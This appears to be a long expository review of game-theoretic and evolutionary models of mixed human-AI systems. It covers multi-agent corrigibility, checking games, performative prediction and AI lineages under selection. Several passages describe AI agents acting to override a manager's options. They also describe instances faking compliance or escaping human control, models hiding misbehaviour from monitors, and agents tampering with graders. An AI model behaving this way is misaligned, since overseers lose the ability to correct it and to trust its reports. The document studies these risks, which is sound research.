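Agrawal and colleagues then consider two agents that each control an advertising campaign, with one human manager overseeing both. The first campaign is worth $u_1$ if it runs alone, and the second is worth $u_2$. If both run, they share a budget and are together worth $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with $\sigma$ and $\beta$ again equal to 1. The table shows the result each agent expects, with the first agent's estimate first.

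| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First agent switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent would wait if the other were off, because it estimates 0.49 for waiting and 0.48 for acting, so both count as individually corrigible. But if both wait, the first agent can raise its estimate from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. The second agent then does better by acting too (0.10 compared with 0.03), and neither gains by returning to waiting. Both acting is the only Nash equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random, although both would expect a much better result if both waited.

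This happens because an agent's choice changes which options the manager has left. Once the second campaign is certain to run, the manager can only decide whether the first runs too. The first agent thinks the second campaign would lose 0.48 alone, but that both together would lose only 0.10, so it acts to prevent the manager from mistakenly choosing the second alone. The second agent reasons the same way about the first campaign.

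In this example, the true payoff is the same for both agents and the manager, so the trouble comes entirely from different beliefs and from the agents' doubts about the manager. If the manager knew the true values and never made mistakes, waiting would always be at least as good as acting, because the manager would choose the best remaining option.

### When corrigibility carries over

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that if the value of both campaigns together is $u_1 + u_2$, the group is corrigible exactly when each agent is. The second campaign then adds the same amount whatever the first agent does, so it can't affect the first agent's decision. The result holds for any number of agents.

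In other cases, one has to look at what an agent's action adds to the other's. If $f(u_1, u_2)$ is the value of both actions together and the second agent is certain to act, the first agent's contribution is

$$z = f(u_1,u_2) - u_2$$

The first agent waits exactly when its beliefs about $z$ satisfy the condition for a single agent. In the advertising example, $z$ is $0.4(u_1-u_2)$, with a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The mean exceeds the limit of half the variance, or 0.16, so the agent acts.

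If the two agents' expectations stay equal and opposite, both acting is an equilibrium under the formula whenever each expects more than 0.3 from its own campaign, so the failure does not depend on the agents being as close to the individual limit of 0.5 as they were in the example. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same kind of failure with several other ways of combining values, but they leave those results for a longer version of the paper.

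The practical advice is to keep agents' actions as independent as possible. For example, the company could give each campaign its own budget, though that would help only if the campaigns didn't also compete for the same customers. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest rewarding agents for coordinating on waiting.

The theory covers two agents who answer to one person, choose at the same moment and can't communicate. Each knows what the other believes, and neither learns anything before choosing. Communication might help, but in the advertising example the first agent would still gain 0.02 by breaking a promise to wait. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had already proposed a framework for the problem, though Agrawal and colleagues describe its results as limited to two special cases. Neither the theory nor the framework shows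 how often real AI agents reason this way.

The problem could be worse with several human overseers. In an earlier draft, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each system would wait for its own government if the other system were switched off. Each gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act, but a system that waits while the other acts gets only 2, so each does best by matching the other's choice. The draft presents this example as an illustration outside its main theory. Unlike in the advertising case, both waiting is also an equilibrium, so an assurance that each country could verify might be enough to get both systems to wait.

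### When a group counts as an agent

People say that a company wants to enter a market or that a country believes its neighbour is a threat. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws on work by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit to suggest that a fully automated corporation could have beliefs and goals distinct from those of the AI agents inside it. A vote among three agents shows how this can happen. They must decide whether to launch a product, and all agree that they should launch it only if it is both safe and legal.

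| | Is it safe? | Is it legal? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second agent | Yes | No | No |
| Third agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but a majority thinks the product is safe, a majority thinks it is legal, and a majority votes against launching it. The group can avoid this contradiction by voting only on safety and legality and then applying the rule, but it will then launch a product that two of its three members would have held back. Predicting whether the group will launch therefore requires knowing the voting procedure as well as the members' opinions.

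The Prague group tests for agency as the philosopher Daniel Dennett does, by asking whether treating something as an agent helps to predict what it does. In a composite agent, the whole and its parts all pass this test. The whole can be weaker than its members, as a university's tea appreciation society is. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that simple AI systems might form such a "super-agent" by accident. Shen and colleagues' consultancy passes the test fairly well, since assuming that it wants profit predicts many of its proposals. The news team whose program contradicted its own documentation passes less well.

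Anderson points out that one can say either that contact with a group made each member worse, or that the group is itself an agent and less aligned than its members. As a remedy, the first description suggests training agents to resist bad influence, while the second draws attention to how the group divides work and makes decisions.

### Relations between a group and its parts

Game theory mostly describes relations between agents at the same level, such as Ana's and Ben's assistants, which the Prague group calls horizontal relations. The group is more interested in vertical relations, which are between a composite agent and its parts. For instance, a company directs its employees, and the employees shape the company. A team within the company may also compete with it for the employees' loyalty.

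Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, so it covers how members influence the group. But a group can also change its members. A cult makes its followers less able to pursue their own goals while the cult becomes better at pursuing its goals. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, the agents who objected lost their influence when others stopped emailing them, and a theory that took the list of participants as fixed would miss this. Economists' models of markets include influence in both directions, since traders set prices and respond to them, but the Prague group considers the kinds of interaction these models allow too narrow.

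In *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with Claude, Jan Kulveit calls the lack of a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents a critical gap in AI safety. The theory he wants would allow for several such layers and describe how the whole and its parts influence each other. It should let people say precisely that a company is exploiting its staff, much as game theory let them define a threat or a betrayal. Kulveit also hopes it would help people specify how an AI system's values should be allowed to develop. One critic agreed that researchers need to know when a system of agents counts as a single agent, but was less convinced that hierarchy is the right way to approach the question.

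Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, wants a theory of agency that applies equally well at every scale, from the parts of one mind to a whole society. His approach, coalitional agency, treats an agent as a coalition of parts with different goals, which could also describe a person with inconsistent wishes. Ngo argues that such a theory has to include conflict inside an agent, which he thinks active inference leaves out. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that explains behaviour as an attempt to make predictions and experience agree.

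A coalition doesn't fit the usual mathematical description of a rational agent, which chooses whatever has the highest expected value. Suppose two equal partners have one prize to award. As a group, they might be indifferent between giving it to the first partner and giving it to the second, but prefer a coin toss to either because it is fair. Expected value rules this out. If both outcomes are worth $V$, the coin toss is worth

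$$\tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}V = V$$

and the group should be indifferent between all three.

One objection to Ngo's approach was that such coalitions are unstable, because the parts could pick a leader at random and let that leader decide everything. The group would then behave like an ordinary rational agent. The reply was that a compromise could leave every part better off than choosing a leader at random. Countries do sometimes become dictatorships, but other countries tend to overtake them. The reply also conceded that coalitional agency still needs much more mathematics before it counts as a theory. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that only five to ten full-time-equivalent researchers work in the area that includes both Kulveit and Ngo.

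## Whether mixed systems settle

Players who start away from a Nash equilibrium may never reach one. People and AI agents keep adjusting to one another. Users check less after a run of good answers, developers retrain their models on what users accept, and users then respond to the new models. A system like this may settle, cycle or keep changing without ever repeating itself. Even if it settles, the result may be bad for people.

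### Replicator dynamics

The most familiar equations for such adjustment come from biology. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) credits Taylor and Jonker with introducing them and Schuster and Sigmund with the name, replicator dynamics. In these equations, strategies that do better than average become more common. If a share $x_i$ of a population uses strategy $i$, which earns $f_i$, and the average payoff is $\bar f$, then

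$$x_i' = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

where the prime means the rate of change over time. Successful animals leave more offspring. Among people, others copy whoever does well, as the users did in Willis and colleagues' simulation. Developers likewise keep and copy the AI agents that perform best.

With only two strategies, the equation simplifies to

$$x' = x(1-x)(f_1 - f_2)$$

Change is slow when nearly everyone does the same thing, because $x(1-x)$ is then small. A strategy that nobody uses can't appear at all.

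### A game of checking

Suppose a share $v$ of people verify the work that AI agents do for them, and a share $q$ of the agents are careless. All the payoffs are invented. Checking costs a person 1 and averts a loss of 4 if the work is careless, so it is worth $4q-1$ more than not checking. Carelessness gains an agent 2 but loses it 5 if a person catches it, so it is worth $2-5v$ more than taking care. (An agent's payoff can simply be whatever its developer rewards.) The replicator equations are

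$$v' = v(1-v)(4q-1), \qquad q' = q(1-q)(2-5v)$$

Both rates are zero at $q = 0.25$ and $v = 0.4$. Checking and not checking are equally good there, and so are care and carelessness, which makes this point a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one. If everyone checked, the agents would all take care, and checking would be a waste of effort.

A local stability test shows what happens after a small disturbance.

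1. Write $x = v - 0.4$ and $y = q - 0.25$ for the distances from the rest point.
2. Linearise the equations, which means keeping only the terms proportional to $x$ or $y$. Near the rest point, $v(1-v)$ is about 0.24 and $4q-1$ equals $4y$, so $x' \approx 0.96y$. In the same way, $y' \approx -0.94x$.
3. Find the eigenvalues, which are the values of $\lambda$ for which a disturbance can change in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$. Here $\lambda^2 \approx -0.9$, so $\lambda \approx \pm 0.95i$.
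4. Inspect the real parts. If all are negative, small disturbances die out. If any is positive, some disturbances grow. An imaginary part means that the system circles as it moves.

The real parts of the eigenvalues are zero in this game, so small disturbances circle the rest point without growing or shrinking. Each lap takes $2\pi/0.95 \approx 6.6$ units of time. If a payoff advantage of 1 multiplies the ratio of checkers to non-checkers by 2.7 in a month, a lap takes 6.6 months.

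A zero real part is inconclusive, because the terms left out in step 2 could make the rest point stable or unstable. Here they do neither, since the quantity $v^2(1-v)^3q(1-q)^3$ stays constant and the system returns to where it started. Hofbauer showed that the rest point in cyclic games of this type is a centre, surrounded by repeating orbits. With other payoffs, it can be a saddle, from which the population moves to one of two stable equilibria. The cars pulling over for an ambulance were in a game of this second type, so a population of them would end up all moving left or all moving right.

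Larger disturbances produce larger loops. If only 10% of people check at first and 25% of agents are careless, they catch few careless agents, so carelessness spreads to 68%. People respond by checking more, up to 77%, which drives carelessness down to about 2%. Checking then seems pointless, so the share of people who do it falls back to 10%.

Over a full loop, checking still averages 40% and carelessness 25%, and people lose an average of 1 per task, as at the rest point. Annual averages would therefore hide the swings. At the worst moments people lose more than 2 per task, which could matter a great deal during an emergency.

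### Costs, delays and imitation

Halving the cost of checking moves the rest point to 12.5% careless agents but leaves the share of people who check at 40%. Doubling the loss to an agent that is caught doesn't change carelessness at the rest point. It halves the share of people who check, because fewer checks are enough to keep agents indifferent between being careful and being careless. Neither change makes the system settle, though the lower cost of checking lengthens a small cycle around the rest point from 6.6 to 8.7 units of time.

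A delay makes the swings grow. If people respond to the level of carelessness from half a time unit earlier, the eigenvalues become about $0.2 \pm 0.88i$, and a small disturbance doubles roughly every 3.5 units. Relying on last quarter's audit could have this effect even if the audit was accurate.

Some changes do make the swings die out. If checking costs more as more people do it, perhaps because qualified reviewers are scarce, and the cost is $0.6 + v$, the rest point is the same but the real part is now −0.12, so disturbances halve about every six units of time. If checking instead becomes easier as it becomes more common, and the cost is $1.4 - v$, the real part is +0.12 and the swings grow.

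The cycle disappears if people who skip checks can pass most of the harm to others. Suppose they bear only 0.8 units of a 4-unit loss. Checking still costs 1 unit, which is more than they would lose by skipping it, so everyone eventually stops checking and all the agents become careless. The eigenvalues at this new rest point are −0.2 and −2, so it is stable. People would be better off in the system that never settles, because its average loss per task is 1 unit, compared with 4 here.

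### How people stop checking

The checking game gives people only two choices. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes five strategies for using AI.

- In reflective augmentation, users treat an answer as something to argue with, and adopt only conclusions they can justify themselves.
- In collaborative synthesis, they develop the work with the AI over several rounds.
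- In supervisory verification, they audit the output before using it.
- In selective offloading, they choose among the other strategies according to what an error would cost.
- In instrumental delegation, they accept the output by default.

Users move between these strategies as their trust changes, as they notice errors and as checking gets easier or harder. Hila predicts three common results. People who want to understand a subject delegate more over time, then pull back when they find mistakes. Wary people keep auditing the important work. People who mainly want to produce a lot settle into accepting whatever the AI gives them, because fluent answers hide errors they would otherwise notice.

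Hila then describes three possible outcomes for a whole population. In "stratified assurance", a lasting minority of reflective and cautious users keeps unchecked use from taking over. In "high-integrity provenance", institutions require people to document where work came from and how they checked it. In "delegation lock-in", even careful users give up checking because they can't keep up with those who work faster without it. Hila treats the choice between delegating and using AI responsibly as a prisoner's dilemma.

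The lock-in argument adapts an economic model by Brian Arthur, in which a technology becomes harder to leave as more people adopt it. Write $n$ for the level of adoption, $P(n)$ for the quality of delegated work, $C$ for the effort it takes and $r$ for the benefit of working the same way as others. The value of delegating is

$$U(n) = \frac{P(n)}{C} + rn$$

Quality may improve at first, but Hila expects it to fall once errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the work.

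In this invented example, $n$ is the share of people who delegate and $r$ is 2. Delegation yields $5.5 - 3n$ in quality per unit of effort. Checked work always yields 3, and people who check also gain $2(1-n)$ from working like one another.

| Share who delegate | Quality per effort, delegated | Total value of delegating | Total value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
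| 100% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

Each person always does better by delegating, so everyone delegates and gets 4.5, although they would have had 5 if everyone had checked. By then, delegated work in itself is worth less than checked work (2.5 compared with 3). But one person who returned to checking would fall from 4.5 to 3, so people would have to change together.

Hila presents no data or simulation, so these equilibria are only possibilities. The prisoner's dilemma also requires that delegating be better for each person whatever others do, but in the checking game delegating stops being better once more than a quarter of the agents are careless. Lock-in therefore requires that people don't notice the errors, don't suffer the consequences themselves, or gain enough from conforming to accept them.

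#### A simulation of social pressure

In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 users who could solve a task alone, accept an AI answer or verify it. The users were simple programs, and no real people or AI systems took part. A user who verified an answer learned how good it was, while one who accepted it unchecked got a weaker and more optimistic impression. Seeing neighbours accept answers unchecked also made doing the same more attractive.

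With a poor AI system and difficult tasks, users verified its answers 29% of the time without this social pressure and 0.2% of the time at the strongest pressure tested. Overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52 on a scale that counts an unchecked wrong answer as 1 and a partly correct one as 0.5. Learning from neighbours' experiences made users' levels of trust more alike but didn't change average overreliance. When users copied one another's beliefs instead, well-connected sceptics slightly reduced average overreliance.

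Biswas also derived when a population could become locked in. Ignoring differences between users, the share $u$ who use AI unchecked comes to rest where

$$u = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta(su-c)}}$$

Here $s$ is the strength of social pressure, $c$ is the advantage of being careful when there is no social pressure, and $\theta$ is how consistently people choose the better option. Two stable states are possible only if $\theta s$ is greater than 4 and $c$ lies in a certain range. For example, with $\theta = 10$, $s = 0.6$ and $c = 0.3$, the population settles at 7% unchecked use if it starts below 50%, and at 93% if it starts above 50%.

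The full simulation didn't show this split. Populations reached the same result whether they started with low or high trust, at every level of pressure and even with $\theta$ at 30. Biswas attributes this partly to differences between users, which smoothed the change. The simulation supports the claim that visible unchecked use can spread, but not that a population gets stuck in that state. Reducing the pressure would restore checking in the simulation, whereas a population that was locked in would need a push past the tipping point.

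The table shows how well several remedies worked under moderate pressure ($s = 0.3$). Regret measures how much worse users' choices were than the best available.

| Remedy | Answers verified | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Make verification visible | 100% | 0.07 |
| Reduce social pressure by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Cut the cost of checking by three-quarters | 12% | 0.24 |

The comparison favours visible verification because Biswas set its strength at 1.0, more than three times the strength of the pressure it had to overcome. Weaker verification brought only partial recovery. The quality of the AI also stayed fixed, so carelessness couldn't change with the amount of checking, as it does in the checking game.

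Settling on delegation can also be good for people. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes an evolutionary model of the collective risk dilemma in which people could choose whether to delegate. Selecting a ready-made agent did best in the long run. The agent kept people to a plan in a game where abandoning it could ruin everyone. According to the review, high inequality may discourage people from delegating in exactly the situations where it would help.

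### Cycles and chaos in learning

Learners can keep changing their strategies even if each follows a sensible rule. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a broad family of learning methods in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is another's loss. From almost any starting point, the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. This holds even if each player uses a different method from the family.

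The checking game can only circle because its state is just two numbers. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) explains that smooth systems of this size end up at rest, in a cycle or in a combination of the two. With three or more numbers, they can also be chaotic, which means they follow fixed rules but tiny differences in the starting point grow until long-range prediction fails. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte, 2020) reports chaos when three players in a ring play ordinary rock-paper-scissors under replicator dynamics. The same game isn't chaotic with two players.

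Games with more players may be less likely to settle. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) generated games with random payoffs, in which players favoured actions that would have worked well in the past. Learning was more likely to reach a single resting point if players forgot the past quickly. When players had long memories and conflicting interests, learning was often chaotic. In one three-player example with 20 actions each, the probability of choosing a given action varied by a factor of up to $10^{20}$. For games with many possible actions, the range of conditions in which players reliably reach one resting point shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows.

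When players' interests mostly agreed, systems without a single resting point usually had several rather than becoming chaotic. Players then settled, but where they settled depended on where they started. This is a milder problem than chaos, although a population could still end up at the worst of these resting points.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that when there are many players with few actions each, a simple learning rule leads to a pure equilibrium, in which nobody chooses at random, in almost all games that have one. This more optimistic result is compatible with that of Sanders and colleagues because the two concern different games and different rules. It doesn't apply to the checking game, which has no pure equilibrium, and people and AI agents may not follow the rule it depends on. Sanders and colleagues' random payoffs aren't a close model of a workplace,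 so their result doesn't show how often real mixed systems are chaotic.

Mistakes sometimes help a system settle. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023) added errors to several models of learning. The resulting equations could produce cycles and chaos, but errors could also suppress chaos and bring players to a Nash equilibrium. In the checking game, the loops spiral inward if a few people switch at random between checking and not checking. Random moves by bots helped people solve the colouring puzzle in a similar way.

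Milionis and colleagues proved that, for some games, no learning rule always reaches equilibrium if the players' next move depends only on their current strategies and not on memory or chance. The proof uses a strict definition of convergence and a version of rock-paper-scissors with unusual coincidences in its payoffs. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that suitable rules exist for games without such coincidences. One is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it, but working out the first step is then as hard as finding the equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient method. They conjecture that any rule guaranteed to reach equilibrium would have the same problem.

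Real people and AI agents have memories and act partly at random, so the impossibility proof doesn't cover them. Milionis and colleagues mention random learning rules that reach approximate equilibria. The theory therefore gives good reason not to assume that a mixed system will settle, but each system has to be checked individually.

### Predictions that change what they predict

AI systems can also unsettle their surroundings without playing a game. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative because they influence the outcome they predict. The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model, but the new model changes the data again.

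Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of customers, and 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default if the bank treated them alike. These numbers are invented, but the equations come from Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin. The bank predicts a default rate of $0.5 + \theta$ for the riskier group and $0.5 - \theta$ for the safer one, and sets its interest rates accordingly. The actual default rates are then $0.7 + \varepsilon\theta$ for the riskier group and $0.3 - \varepsilon\theta$ for the safer one, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the predictions' effect on defaults.

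Each time the bank retrains, it matches its prediction to the latest data, so

$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.2 + \varepsilon\,\theta_t$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the bank starts by treating everyone alike, its successive predictions for the riskier group are 50%, 70%, 74% and 74.8%, approaching 75%. A model that predicts 75% for this group is performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged.

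For more general models, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can change when the model's parameters change by a given amount. Strong convexity, $\gamma$, describes how sharply the model's error rises as its parameters move away from the best ones for fixed data. Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how quickly the slope of the error can change with the data or the parameters. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the distance shrinks if this ratio is less than 1. In the bank example, each round multiplies the distance by 0.2.

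Retraining can fail to converge if the condition doesn't hold. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when an app forecasts at least a 50% chance of congestion, and use it otherwise. The road is empty after a high forecast and congested after a low one. An app that retrained on each day's result would alternate between forecasts of 100% and 0% forever. A constant forecast of 50% would have a smaller average error, but retraining would never reach it.

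The condition guarantees convergence, but some models that violate it may still settle. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that convergence is possible without strong convexity, which neural networks generally lack, under somewhat different assumptions about how the data respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers data that respond only partly. If $\alpha$ is the smallest part that doesn't respond, the limit on the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ rises to $\gamma/((1-\alpha)\beta)$, so it doubles when $\alpha$ is one half.

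Applying the condition to people would require measuring how strongly they respond. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, one turn of the loop about doubled the bias, which gives a rough idea of the strength of that response.

The bank's model meets the condition, and its final predictions match the actual default rates exactly. But 75% of the riskier group now default instead of 70%, while defaults in the safer group have fallen from 30% to 25%. The bank could reduce its average squared error further by predicting 83% for the riskier group and charging them accordingly. About 77% of them would then default, so the prediction would be too high, but their outcomes would be easier to predict and the average error would still fall. Neither retraining nor minimising the error penalises the extra defaults.

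## What happens as AI depends less on people

The bank that overcharges its riskier customers still needs customers, which limits how badly it can treat them. Companies also need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions may have less reason to serve people, even if every system does what its principal wants.

AI systems depend on people too, because people build, power and repair them. In 1863 Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly for that reason. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines when this is true and what happens as the dependence shrinks. Jan Kulveit and others have raised a similar question about economies, cultures and states, under the name "gradual disempowerment".

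### AI lineages and shared shocks

Lo and Zhao treat AI systems as an evolving population. Each individual, or instance, is a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. A lineage is a set of instances with the same inherited policy, such as a family of models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year. A model that earns more revenue and attention becomes more common because its earnings pay for more copies, and this can happen without the instances wanting to reproduce.

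In each generation, an AI instance either puts all its resources into copying itself, which makes it self-directed, or spends some of them on a service to people, such as public health, which makes it aligned. This sense of "aligned" differs from individual alignment, because an assistant that pleases its user and helps nobody else could count as self-directed.

Self-directed instances grow faster in ordinary times because they don't use resources to help people. But sometimes a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure or the energy supply, hits every instance at once. The instances then need to be restored, and people may prefer to restore those that have helped them.

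Helping people gives an AI lineage an advantage only if people prefer to help that lineage in return. Without this preference, making people healthier and richer lets them do more for AI in general, which benefits the lineage's rivals just as much.

### The favoured mixture

In replicator dynamics, strategies with above-average payoffs spread. Here a shock affects a whole lineage, and a lineage that loses everything once can't recover, so selection favours the highest average logarithm of growth. If a share $f$ of a lineage's instances is aligned, this average is

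$$p\ln\big[(1-s)h_H + h_A + f(2s-1)h_H\big] + (1-p)\ln\big[m(1-cf)\big]$$

The first logarithm is growth after a shock and the second is growth in an ordinary generation. The symbols mean the following.

- $p$ is the probability of a shock in one AI generation.
- $c$ is the fraction of its resources that an aligned instance gives up.
- $s$ is targeting accuracy. People help an aligned instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$, so 1 is perfect targeting and 0.5 is help at random.
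- $h_H$ is the number of new instances that human help adds for each instance helped after a shock.
- $h_A$ is the number that each instance produces after a shock without human help.
- $m$ is the number that a self-directed instance produces in an ordinary generation.

If people give no extra rewards in ordinary times and $s$ is above 0.5, growth is highest when the aligned share is

$$f_A^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{1-s}{2s-1} - (1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

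If the formula gives a value below 0, the favoured share is 0, and if it gives a value above 1, the share is 1. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance against shocks. The second subtracts the help that self-directed instances receive anyway, and the third subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

The first term comes from the case with perfect targeting and no self-restoration, where the average is $p\ln(fh_H) + (1-p)\ln[m(1-cf)]$. Its slope with respect to $f$ is zero when $p/f = (1-p)c/(1-cf)$, which simplifies to $f = p/c$.

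Suppose that a shock comes in 2% of generations and that helping people costs 5% of an instance's resources.

| Conditions | Calculation | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect targeting, no self-restoration | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.40 |
| $s = 0.9$, no self-restoration | 0.40 − 0.1225 | 0.28 |
| $s = 0.9$, $h_A/h_H = 0.2$ | 0.2775 − 0.245 | 0.03 |

In the first case, the first shock wipes out a fully self-directed lineage. A fully aligned lineage survives shocks well but grows 5% more slowly in every ordinary generation. A lineage with 40% aligned instances grows only 2% more slowly in those generations but recovers less after a shock. If the mixed and fully aligned lineages start out equal, the mixed one is typically about 3.4 times as large after 100 generations.

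Alignment disappears easily in this example. Selection favours zero alignment if targeting accuracy is below about 0.78, even when a lineage cannot restore itself. Once a lineage can restore itself 41% as well as people can, selection favours zero alignment even with perfect targeting.

Rewards in ordinary times are a stronger incentive. If people also give each instance they help a bonus worth a fraction $B$ of normal output, full alignment is best when $(2s-1)B$ is at least $c$. If $s$ is 0.9, a bonus of 6.25% would be enough.

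### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage could spend resources on its own backup systems instead of on people. In the example with $s = 0.9$, each unit spent on helping people returns $16h_H$ in help after a shock. Once a unit spent on backups returns more than that, selection favours backups alone and the aligned share drops straight to zero.

The incentive can also disappear without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed amount after each shock, $h_H$ falls as the AI population grows, because each instance gets a smaller share of the help. With $s = 0.9$, alignment disappears once $h_A/h_H$ reaches about 0.23. If the ratio starts at 0.1, this happens when the AI population reaches about 2.3 times its original size. Shocks can shrink the population and bring alignment back for a while, but if AI can keep growing without human help, the loss eventually becomes permanent.

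People may also stop targeting their help at the AI systems that are helpful. Finding out which systems are helpful takes time and money, and the benefits also reach people who never check, so targeting is a public good. Lo and Zhao compare people who target with people who help at random. In the running example, if those who target are right 90% of the time, at least 69% of the population must target before selection favours any alignment.

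When everyone shares the benefits equally, the people who target always do worse than the rest because only they do the work of checking. Targeting therefore dies out, and alignment is lost too. If the people who target can keep some of the benefits for themselves, targeting can survive, but only if enough people already do it.

This half of the model is less realistic because it treats targeting as an inherited trait that spreads over human generations. Real people can hire inspectors or change the law within a few years. They would still be tempted to let others do this, just as people in the checking game skipped checks when most of the harm fell on somebody else.

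### When some alignment is too little

Selection can favour some help for people without favouring enough of it. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at the rate

$$\gamma_H + \Lambda\,[f\beta_+ - (1-f)\beta_-]$$

where $\gamma_H$ is its growth rate without AI, $\beta_+$ is the benefit of aligned activity, $\beta_-$ is the harm from self-directed activity, and $\Lambda$ is the influence of AI, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If that influence can rise without limit, the aligned share must be at least $\beta_-/(\beta_+ + \beta_-)$ to keep AI from making human growth negative in the end. When benefit and harm are equally strong, that is one half, so even the 0.40 from the most favourable case is too little.

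Whether people die out depends on whether AI can restore itself. If it can't, a shrinking human population gives AI less help, the next shocks reduce the AI population, and AI's harmful influence falls. As long as that influence has an upper limit, the human population can't fall to zero in this version of the model. If AI can restore itself and outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually falls to zero.

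Chance can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of shocks from the same starting point, assuming that people's capacity to help AI grew with their population. In 52% of the runs, the aligned share passed the required level within ten human generations, after which the human population and the aligned share reinforced each other's growth. One of these runs had five shocks in the first human generation, while a run with only one shock ended in human decline because AI had become abundant before people could offer it enough help.

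These outcomes are less alarming as forecasts than they sound, because Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI reduces the human population and don't model the food, energy or income through which it might do so.

### Alignment under control

While people still decide which systems to deploy, they can restrict the copying of instances they judge to be self-directed, so they don't have to rely on gratitude. Some instances might respond by faking compliance or by copying themselves outside human control. The table shows how fast each type grows, relative to a self-directed instance with no penalty. Complying takes 10% of an instance's resources, faking compliance takes 15% and escaping human control takes 20%. The judgements are wrong 10% of the time.

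| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a weaker penalty, self-direction does better. A stronger one backfires because the judges sometimes punish compliant instances by mistake, while faking always works. Assuming that faking always works may make strong penalties look worse than they are, since judges who caught some of the fakes could safely punish more severely.

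Real systems sometimes hide misbehaviour from their judges. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid it and continued. Lo and Zhao also cite the 2026 evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system.

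Even genuine alignment can fade after people give up control. The share of AIs that are aligned then moves towards the level the remaining incentives favour, however high it was before. Suppose people help AIs at random, shocks are rare, and a fully aligned lineage's growth factor is 5% smaller than a self-directed one's in each generation. After 50 generations, the aligned lineage's size relative to the self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$).

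More accurate targeting can slow the decline so much that it is hard to notice. In three simulated cases with 50 AI generations per human generation, the aligned share averaged at least 0.87 during the first human generation after control ended. The share was falling toward values between 0.20 and 0.48, but typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close. Someone who checked soon after control ended could easily mistake the alignment for permanent.

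### How well the assumptions hold

The favoured mixture requires instances of one lineage to act independently. Lo and Zhao find that if they always act as one, the lineage can't spread its risk, so selection favours either full alignment or none. The shares of 0.40, 0.28 and 0.03 in the worked example become 1, 0 and 0. Real copies fall somewhere between these two extremes, but 96% of Ezaki and colleagues' warned agents chose the same road, so independence can't be assumed.

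The model also needs shocks that destroy every instance except those restored by people or by the lineage itself. Lo and Zhao know of no record of such events from which to estimate $p$. They mention that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. This shows how many instances may share a technology, but if they all failed, the company could presumably restart them from a saved copy. The people who restored them would work for the developer, which has a reason to restore whatever sells. Targeting accuracy would then depend on how well sales reflect the benefit to people in general.

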